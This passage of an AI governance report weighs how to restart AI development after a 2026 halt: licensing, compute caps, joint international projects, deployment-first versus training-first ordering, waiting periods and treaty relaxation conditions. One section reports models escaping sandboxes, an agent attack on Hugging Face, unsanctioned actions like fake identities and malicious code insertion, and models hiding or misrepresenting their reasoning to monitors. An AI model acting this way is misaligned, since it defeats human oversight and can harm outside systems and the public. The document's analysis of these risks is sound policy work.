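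Yet the same August article, also from the AI Futures Project, calls a risk ceiling enforced by outside assessors its best guess at the ideal system, provided they do the job well. If a company could switch to a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much computation for the same result, a risk ceiling would reward the switch, but under a compute limit the company would use up its allowance ten times as fast. In November, the group objected mainly that the science of risk assessment is not ready and that slowing down cannot wait for it. For now, Westover prefers blunter rules, such as a cap on the computation companies use for AI research.

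Compute limits also require judgement if they apply only to some kinds of work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on research that improves capabilities, but they admit that such research is hard to define precisely. An auditor who misclassifies one computing job is still likely to do less harm than one who accepts a bad safety case, because the first mistake lets progress run slightly too fast and the second may let a dangerous model through.

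The best reply to Westover is that a safety case can be made before deployment. Amodei's risk assessments would begin when training does and cover security as well as the model's behaviour, which answers much of the complaint about acting too late. Lifland supports these assessments and the government's power to block models, even though the decisions would be contested, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own gains. The remaining dispute is whether safety cases can be the main restraint on development.

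The cliff comparison is less apt after a halt, because developers would be asking to start rather than promising to stop. The lack of convincing safety cases would matter more. A strict regulator would reject every frontier model, in effect continuing the full halt, while a lenient one would approve models on weak arguments. Combining a compute ceiling with safety cases would be safer. Every licensed developer would have to stay under the ceiling, however good its arguments, and would also need a safety case for each large run below it. This would limit the damage from a bad decision, and the ceiling could stay in place until risk assessment had improved.

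### What American rules allow today

The United States has no law that would support such a licence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. According to Perez, the order's only firm enforcement power concerns crimes already committed. The order tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

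The order does provide for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to certain frontier models. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, an earlier draft had a 90-day access window, which the final version cut to 30 days. The loudest critics of the draft feared that it would slow American companies in the race with China. Others worried that a voluntary review could become compulsory licensing.

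Some think AI development has already restarted under licence. The administration reportedly finished a framework for the reviews in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public does not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

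An unpublished system of this kind lets officials hold up a product, which is the main drawback of licensing, but lacks the safeguards that make licensing fair. A new company cannot prepare for conditions it has never seen. Amodei would pair the government's power to block models with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, contrasts this proposal with the export directive against Anthropic in June, which he calls "standardless".

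The White House accord of September 2026 comes closer to a list of licence conditions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
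- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

A legislature could turn these into legal requirements with little rewriting, a possibility the accord mentions. For now, a company that ignores the accord has no licence to lose, and the accord sets no level of risk at which training must stop. According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

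### Four models for a joint project

In a joint project, governments would do the most advanced work together instead of licensing companies to do it separately. MAGIC, proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues, would create a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which companies from several countries develop AI slowly under an international deal. Two existing institutions, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and Intelsat (the satellite organisation that began in 1964), are also models. The last two rows of the table are an attempt to apply their rules to AI.

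| Model | Members | Control of the weights | What outsiders may do | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that joins the ban; only vetted researchers work inside | The consortium | Build narrow systems and train below 10^24 FLOP | Scientific results for all members, later a share of economic gains |
| Plan A | The US and China first, then other states with large AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain | Probably each company, under its own government | Catch up with the frontier if they accept the deal's limits | Public research |
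| CERN | States that pay according to national income | The laboratory, unless it published them | Build rival projects | Published results |
| Intelsat | States that invest according to their use | The organisation | Build national systems, and international ones after consultation | Service open to all countries, returns for investors |

MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for science and medicine, and would release results only after checking that they were safe. Its researchers would also experiment with the largest existing models and try to build provably safe systems that were just as capable. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the systems more capable; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), a related policy proposal, argues that a worldwide compute cap would let MAGIC do this research without being drawn into a race.

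MAGIC separates permitted from forbidden work more clearly than any of the other proposals, but Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave out its political feasibility and the laws needed to enforce the ban. They also admit that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs on which the sequence depends. If those designs were never developed, MAGIC would deliver only narrow AI.

Plan A proposes a joint regime rather than a joint laboratory. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary of the plan that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check what the others were doing. To discourage cheating, each side's newest data centres would be located where the other could destroy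 them if the deal collapsed, an arrangement the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

CERN is the most familiar comparison for a joint AI project, but probably the least useful one. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as a project that keeps control of a technology by concentrating resources in one place. But no treaty forbids other countries from building particle accelerators, and American laboratories competed with CERN for decades. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, which for an AI project could mean publishing the weights. CERN shows that rival nations can share an expensive machine and govern it with one vote each, but it has never had to keep a dangerous product secret or stop others from making one.

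Intelsat is closer to what a leading power might accept. The United States was well ahead in satellite technology in 1964. Its company Comsat managed the system and began with about 61% of the investment and votes. Other countries joined anyway because they got a service they could not quickly have built themselves. The American share fell as other countries used the system more. An AI project could likewise give the United States most of the votes at first and reduce its share on an agreed timetable.

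Intelsat's near-monopoly did not last, even though members planning their own international satellites had to consult it first, partly to avoid doing it serious economic harm. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation in 1971, and in 1984 President Reagan opened the way for private American competitors. A rival satellite system cost Intelsat some revenue, but a single rival building superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a joint AI project.

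### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

The nearest precedent for an international monopoly on a dangerous technology is a 1946 plan for atomic energy that was never adopted. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented it to the United Nations that June. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could have used its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for violations.

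The dispute was largely about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and give up its stock only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, which would have disarmed the United States before it could check that nobody else was building one. It also wanted to keep the veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

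A joint AI project would raise the same problem. The United States would have to give up a lead over China that Westover estimates at several months. China would have to accept limits, and probably inspectors, while the United States still had the better models.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development first impose their own national bans, which could then become a treaty and eventually MAGIC. This would be less of a sacrifice than destroying atomic bombs, because a country that stops training keeps its chips, staff and existing models, and can start again if others refuse to join. Westover similarly argues that a company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing down now is more believable than one that promises to stop later.

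Handing over model weights or dismantling data centres would be hard to undo, so these steps should come last, after each side has seen the other comply with limits that are quick to reverse. This order would not have satisfied everyone in 1946, when Stalin had good reasons to want a bomb whatever the Americans did. It might not satisfy a government today that was determined to reach superintelligence first.

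### Power and secrecy

A joint project could give very few people enormous power. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies align superintelligent AI, a tiny group or a single person could control the world's only such systems for some months and use them to take over. MAGIC would make that concentration of power official policy. The MAGIC paper proposes that member states share control, but it gives no voting rules and does not explain who could overrule the laboratory's management.

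Safeguards inside the laboratory would help a little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends response plans for an internal power grab and a risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, that would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. But people seizing control of a project could probably dismiss its monitors, so some of the checks have to be outside it. Member states could, for example, hold separate keys to the data centre, so that no large run could start unless several of them agreed.

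This danger is smaller under Plan A, because many companies in many countries would have similar systems. Public research would also make it harder for one government to train a secret loyalty into a model. But there would be more developers, any of which could have an accident or have its model weights stolen.

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be one of the most secure facilities on Earth, with computers cut off from the internet, researchers divided into separate groups, and prison for anyone who leaks secrets. They cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a project that stayed secret although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. It did stay secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. A joint AI project would also have to recruit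 from countries that were spying on one another.

A single laboratory would be easier to guard than several companies, but it would also be a more valuable target than any one of them. Westover thinks foreign governments could already steal algorithms from the companies. A thief without large data centres could not do much with stolen training methods, but could still use the weights of a finished model, since Barnett notes that a few chips are enough to run one.

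MAGIC and Plan A differ sharply on publishing research. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that a method for making small models safer could also make large ones more capable, so MAGIC would vet its work before sharing it, even with member states. Plan A would publish everything so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough. Openness works well if inspectors can track nearly all the chips, but if they can't, it gives a secret project methods it would otherwise have to develop itself.

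### Incumbents, internal rivals and states outside

Licensing tends to favour large companies. They can afford auditors and lawyers, and regulators often have to hire their former staff. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If a licensing law adopted those standards, the first applicants would be judged by rules they had written themselves. A government could reduce this advantage by publishing its criteria and the reasons for each decision, and by allowing appeals. It could also pay for the audits itself, which would save small developers the cost and stop companies from choosing lenient auditors.

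A joint laboratory would remove the commercial incumbents but could become an incumbent itself. Under Miotti's treaty, the agency researching advanced AI would also adjust the compute thresholds and could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Its staff would therefore judge their own work. A separate body, whose funding and staff careers do not depend on the answer, should decide whether to lift the ban.

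Rivalry could also continue inside the project. Member states might compete to place their own scientists in important posts, or take part mainly to learn enough to leave. MAGIC would bar departing researchers from working on similar projects, but the ban would be hard to enforce against a government that had called its citizens home. Hausenloy and colleagues consider splitting the work among fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This might produce more ideas, but each team would also want to finish first. The project could limit the damage by requiring every team to pass the same safety checks before any of them moved to a larger model.

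States left out of the project would have the most reason to undermine it. MAGIC would be open to every country, and even members without access to its research would share in the benefits. Countries that refused to join would face export controls on advanced chips. It is unclear how attractive this offer would be, because members would give up their own frontier AI immediately for benefits that might be years away. Useful early products, such as new medicines from the narrow systems, would make the offer easier to accept.

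Rodriguez and Cox are fairly optimistic about the risk from a state that stays outside or cheats. They report that about 99% of the computation relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, though, the remaining 1% would be 200,000, twice the 100,000 that Barnett gives as a high figure for training a frontier model. Those chips are scattered among many owners, so gathering them secretly would be difficult. But a secret project would be dangerous if it reached the level of capability that had caused the halt, even if it lagged behind the leaders. The longer the joint project lasted, the fewer chips a secret project would need to reach that level.

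## Should deployment or training restart first?

Either can restart first, and the better order depends on the danger that led to the halt. A deployment-first restart lets companies run their existing models for customers but not train stronger ones. A training-first restart lets them train and study stronger models but not release them. Even without a halt, the leading AI companies do something similar, since the public cannot use their strongest models.

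### Selling existing models first

Deployment can restart quickly because the models exist and customers know how to use them. Fable 5's return in July needed a new classifier but no new frontier training run. A model that has been on the market also has a record of use, including uses that testers never thought of, and a regulator can look at what went wrong. The record covers only that model, though, and a stronger successor may fail in new ways.

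The main drawback of restarting deployment first is that sales pay for the next training run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will expand computing power in steps, checking what deployed products earn before deciding whether to invest more. If deployment restarted first, those investors would see promising revenue while training was still illegal. They might then pay for data centres that could not yet be used for training, and the owners would have a large financial interest in getting the ban lifted.

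Dependence on sales can also pressure a company to loosen its safeguards. In September, as its stock-market filing approached, Anthropic announced that its new models' safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Better-aimed classifiers could produce the same figures without reducing safety, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered its standards. But interruptions annoy customers, and a company that could earn money only from existing models would be under more pressure to reduce them.

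### Training stronger models and keeping them in-house

The case for training first is that researchers can't study a model that doesn't exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a version of this order in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach human-level general AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill them, so even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept much less risk, and would have less reason to reach human-level AI quickly.

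Anthropic already uses a model that it does not plan to release. Its August risk report described "Model 2", which noticeably improved on earlier models at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, all of which can help build a successor. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

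Some employees want to make this arrangement permanent for the strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Employees are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some would stop training new ones. The companies could still use models they kept internal to build products for business, science or mathematics, and sell those.

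The public could gain a good deal from models it can't use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can use the theorem. A drug company could receive a promising molecule without access to the model that designed it. But Anthropic or OpenAI would then choose which problems to work on, and a hospital or small business with an unusual problem might wait a long time.

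AI models can cause harm without being publicly released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and this year's incidents support that. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from their own sandboxes. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

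Studying a stronger model in private may also teach researchers less than they hope. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for human monitors. Researchers could then collect months of reassuring evidence about a model that behaves differently elsewhere. And if staff use the model for ordinary work before testing is finished, it can help build an even stronger one. A training-first restart therefore needs strict limits on internal deployment.

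### Reserving most chips for customers

Lifland and colleagues set out a deployment-first sequence in August 2026. It begins with a temporary stop to all improvement of frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use 100% of their compute for external inference (running models for customers), so even a small training run would break the rule. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, it is an open question whether inspectors could quickly confirm that chips were doing only inference.

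Lifland and colleagues regard the full stop as a stopgap. In the next step, training could resume within a small budget. At least 70% of a company's compute would still serve customers, and at least 25% would go to safety research whose code and results the company published, with limited exceptions. That leaves

100% − 70% − 25% = 5%

for everything else, including research that makes models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access would check the shares. The government would track the capabilities of the best models, partly with private tests that companies could not prepare for, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

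These percentages are examples, but they would mean a drastic change. The November proposal by Larsen and Dean describes an illustrative company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers. Cutting the 64% to 5% would leave about one-thirteenth of the compute it had for that research. Larsen and Dean propose a milder limit, which would cap capabilities research directly, for example at 15%, and let the company divide the rest between customers, safety work and other uses.

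The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a similar shift, but only after automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have incentives to move chips and staff towards inference, new applications or safety work. The plan would preserve more of today's progress, but the government would have to set the threshold correctly and notice when a company crossed it.

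Giving customers most of the chips may not be the best way to fund safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a company that could take extra compute for safety from its customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers early on reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial chance was lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced the chance by at most one more percentage point.

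That result depends heavily on what Gan's imaginary regulator is allowed to do. The regulator has a deadline for every capability milestone, so the model rules out a long slowdown from the start. Lifland and colleagues want compute minimums partly to make AI arrive later, a benefit that Gan's deadlines restrict. The model is more useful to a government that has already decided how much delay it will accept.

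### How a company could get around the shares

A company could first dispute how its compute is categorized. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company spends 4% of its compute on safeguard classifiers and leaves another 7% idle. Together these would take up 11%, more than twice what the August minimums leave over. A law would have to specify whether a classifier that screens customers' requests counts as serving customers, and whether idle chips count at all.

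A company may also save customers' conversations and train its next model on them, which is why the accounts proposed by Larsen and Dean show separately how much customer inference feeds back into training (2% in their example). Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that training itself can use inference. A company can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, keep the best answers and use them to train a better model. Most of the computation in this process might be inference, so the 70% minimum has to count only inference for outside customers.

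Even real customers might do AI research. A friendly start-up could rent a large amount of inference, use it to look for better training methods and sell the results back to the developer. The developer would meet its minimum while the research continued at another company. To prevent this, auditors would need to know roughly what large customers were doing. Larsen and Dean's logs would not always show this, because they would contain no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the developer to keep their data.

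The safety minimum has a cleverer defence against false labels, which is that companies would have to publish the work they count towards it. Auditors would then not have to decide whether each project was really about safety, because few companies would use a quarter of their compute on improvements that rivals could copy. But some research helps with both safety and capabilities, and publishing it would help every developer, including those in countries without a limit.

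A dishonest company could also do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every limit on AI research needs audited compute accounts, even a limit that doesn't mention compute. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic accounting method could not withstand determined cheating, but think that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be larger than the whole 5% allowance, and a company could do more than twice the permitted research without being caught. The same error would matter less under a 15% cap.

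The percentage limit would also weaken as a company grew, even if the company followed it honestly. If a company doubled its number of chips every year, 5% of its total would equal 64% of its original total after about 3.7 years. The government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the absolute amount of research compute instead.

### Making researchers wait for new models

Waiting periods suit a training-first restart because they let companies train and test a model while delaying the use most likely to speed up AI development. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, with companies allowed to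 use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

Elifland and romeo (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, distinguish deployment lags from a freeze in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. Under a nine-month lag, researchers keep getting stronger models, but always nine months late. Under a freeze, the government sets a capability level, and nobody may use a model above it for AI research. A freeze is stricter if models keep improving, but it requires a reliable test of capability, while a lag mostly requires a reliable date for each model.

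The date can be hard to fix because a company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a procedure:

1. The company sends an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights.
2. For a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and later up to 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
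3. When the period ends, they may use it for other internal work. In an emergency, the auditor can release a named checkpoint early, for example to stop a harmful model that is already causing damage.

The wait would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. A company therefore could not avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, because their combined effect would eventually count as substantial.

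Developers could continue training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered halting that too, but expected developers to respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing, and expected better training methods to accumulate in the meantime. If training continues, a company could finish a dangerous model while testers are still examining an earlier version. That risk is reasonable when the main worry is AI-driven research, but not if the training itself might produce a model that escapes.

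### How much time the limits would buy

Forecasts for these measures differ greatly. The table includes estimates by Lifland, by Larsen and Dean, and by Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

| Limit | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
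| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
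| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period, unlike a pretraining delay, slows research itself, but only by limiting researchers to the best model that has completed its wait. Gould and Bostock explain that this model is only slightly behind the newest one.

Still, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days in their results. A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose AI does all the research, and capability A grows at a speed proportional to the capability of the best model that researchers may use. If they must wait L days for each model, then

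A′(t) = k × A(t − L)

where k is the growth rate without a wait. The new growth rate, r, satisfies r = k × e^(−rL). With a 60-day wait, capability that would have doubled every 365 days doubles every 405. If it would have doubled every 30 days, it now takes 60. The wait therefore has most effect when progress is fastest, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod". Real human researchers would keep working during the wait, so this calculation exaggerates the slowdown.

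The published estimates also rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, although Amodei's version would cover only significant ones. Lifland also says these figures are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock got similar results, but they used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. If that model overestimates how much AI will speed up AI research, all the waiting-period figures could be wrong in the same direction.

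Even so, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months, less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped in September to gain from pacing. Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap is closer to that goal, but they call it rough and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a cap to a lag, but would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag would have lasting effects on how companies develop AI.

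### What piles up while training is halted

A halt on training can end with a jump in capability, known as an overhang, if companies keep gathering chips, data and ideas. Suppose that in each year of a two-year halt, a company doubles its chips and better algorithms triple what it can do with each one. When training resumes, the company has 4 times the chips and 9 times the efficiency, so its first run could be equivalent to one 36 times as large as its last. Customers' conversations during the halt could also supply new training data.

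Such a jump would be dangerous because developers would skip the models in between, even if AI ended up no more capable than it would have been without a halt. Researchers would normally test their safety methods on each of those models before facing the next. After a jump, they would have to trust methods they had tried only on much weaker models.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid catch-up requires the government to lift the limit suddenly or companies to evade it. It also requires that progress can return to roughly where it would have been without the limit. This second condition may fail if the halt also covers research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute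 also halves the growth in task length. If a halt stopped all experiments and no better algorithms appeared, the jump in the earlier example would be 4-fold instead of 36-fold.

The paper acknowledges that its assumption is contestable. The assumption rules out AI continuing to improve its own software without more chips. A compute shortage might even lead researchers to efficient methods they had neglected when chips were plentiful, and some of those methods might work just as well in a large training run.

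Evidence about real halts is thin, because this year's lasted only weeks. The most direct evidence is Lifland's estimate that continuing research cancels about 94% of the six-week pretraining delay, although this comes from a forecast. A longer halt might have a different effect, especially if companies could no longer afford their researchers. But the estimate is a strong reason not to rely on a ban that covers only large training runs.

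*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause ending before the most dangerous period may add no time to that period, and could even shorten it. It therefore favors limits that a government can tighten or loosen as it learns more.

Restarting deployment first adds to the chip stockpile, because customers pay for hardware that could later be used for training. Under the August scheme's full stop, a company might end with ten times as many chips as it started with, all running models for customers, and could switch most of them to training overnight. Restarting training first avoids much of this build-up, but only because companies have already used their chips to make more powerful models. Stockpiled chips are safer than those models, because chips can't do anything dangerous until somebody trains or runs a model on them.

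### The order for each danger

If a government halted AI because people were misusing it, training could restart before release. Criminals can't use a model that stays on a company's secure servers, though the company would need to secure the weights before training began. It could then develop safeguards on the model itself instead of guessing what a future one will do. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic did this voluntarily in April, refusing to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. Existing models that give criminals little help could stay on sale throughout.

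If the halt was about losing control of AI, deployment should restart first, beginning with older models that have a good safety record. Amodei is right that researchers can learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, but they already have plenty of powerful models to study before anyone needs to train another. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and Mills's sources describe some as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. When training restarts, it should be within a small research budget, and staff should have to wait a long time before using the new models to build their successors.

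A government worried about both dangers should follow the loss-of-control order and let deployment restart before training. This would delay progress more, but a model that can escape during testing can cause harm before the company has decided whether to release it. Before allowing sales to resume, the government should also decide how it will stop the growing stock of chips from being switched to training all at once.

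## How could a limit on training be raised in steps?

Governments could raise a limit on training in steps by agreeing in advance on what must happen before each increase. Finke, writing about a treaty that caps training compute, calls each such requirement a relaxation condition. A condition that ends the treaty permanently is also a termination condition. Under a compute cap, the two differ only in degree, because a cap raised far enough no longer restricts anyone.

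Past treaties are little help in writing either kind. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the limits once they had achieved their purpose. The treaties mainly deal with countries that want to leave before then.

### A fixed cap is already a slow restart

A fixed cap on training loosens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves g times a year, a cap of C allows the equivalent of C × g^t after t years. If g is 3, the cap allows the equivalent of 27 times the original limit after three years. If governments then raise the cap tenfold, it allows the equivalent of 270 times the original limit, although they will probably announce only the tenfold increase.

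To hold capability steady for three years, governments would have to cut the cap to a twenty-seventh of its original level. A true tenfold increase from there would bring it to 37% of the original level, so the cap could still be lower after the treaty's first real relaxation than when the treaty began.

The table gives illustrative results for other values of g, starting from the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

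| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | What the fixed cap allows after 3 years | After a tenfold increase | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times the original | 80 times | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3 | 27 times | 270 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 10^21 FLOP |
| 20 | 8,000 times | 80,000 times | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |

Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3 or 4. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gets a median of about 10 by comparing individual models directly, but describes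 that method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025, and forecasts about 20 for the following year.

MIRI's figures describe how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. This is the right measure for a cap, since the worry is that someone will reach the old frontier with a much smaller training run. But developers who catch up often do so partly by training on the outputs of stronger models, and there would be no new stronger models during a halt.

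A cap might also slow the efficiency gains that erode it, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in a decade (roughly 1.35 times a year) for runs of 10^16 FLOP, against about 3,360-fold (roughly 2.25 times a year) at much larger scales. But the MIRI agreement's limit is 100 million times larger than 10^16 FLOP, so the higher rate is the better guide for runs near that limit.

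If g is near 10, lowering the cap soon stops being practical. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored, could do 10^21 FLOP in less than a day. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research for this reason. They add that progress can come in jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If a research ban brought g down to 1.3, training at a fixed cap would, after three years, be equivalent to using only about 2.2 times the original computation.

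Governments shouldn't set a schedule years ahead based on an assumed value of g. Under Miotti's draft treaty, members would review the cap at least once a year and would be expected to lower it. Under the MIRI agreement, a technical body could test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of computation now achieves.

### Seven conditions for loosening a limit

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

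- **Accuracy** is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or opponents of AI try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability** is how easily everyone can tell that developers or governments have met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how much room it leaves a country to change its mind.
- **Precedent** is how well similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from AI. Such governments would want the limits to last exactly as long as the danger does.

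| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
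| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that scores high on accuracy. No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the "medium" accuracy for an absence of incidents looks generous, since Finke admits that a period without incidents under a cap may reveal little about what would happen without the cap.

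A condition can also give one country too much power. If the limits end only when a particular state has joined a global project, that state can keep them in force by staying out. An expert council could cause a similar problem if governments asked it to estimate the overall risk from AI, because they might weigh the dangers differently and resent being bound by its answer. Finke suggests giving the council a list of specific problems to judge instead, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

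### Finke's five-year plan

Finke recommends that the treaty end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke models this approach on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries committed to research on the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was being depleted, Finke would apply the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

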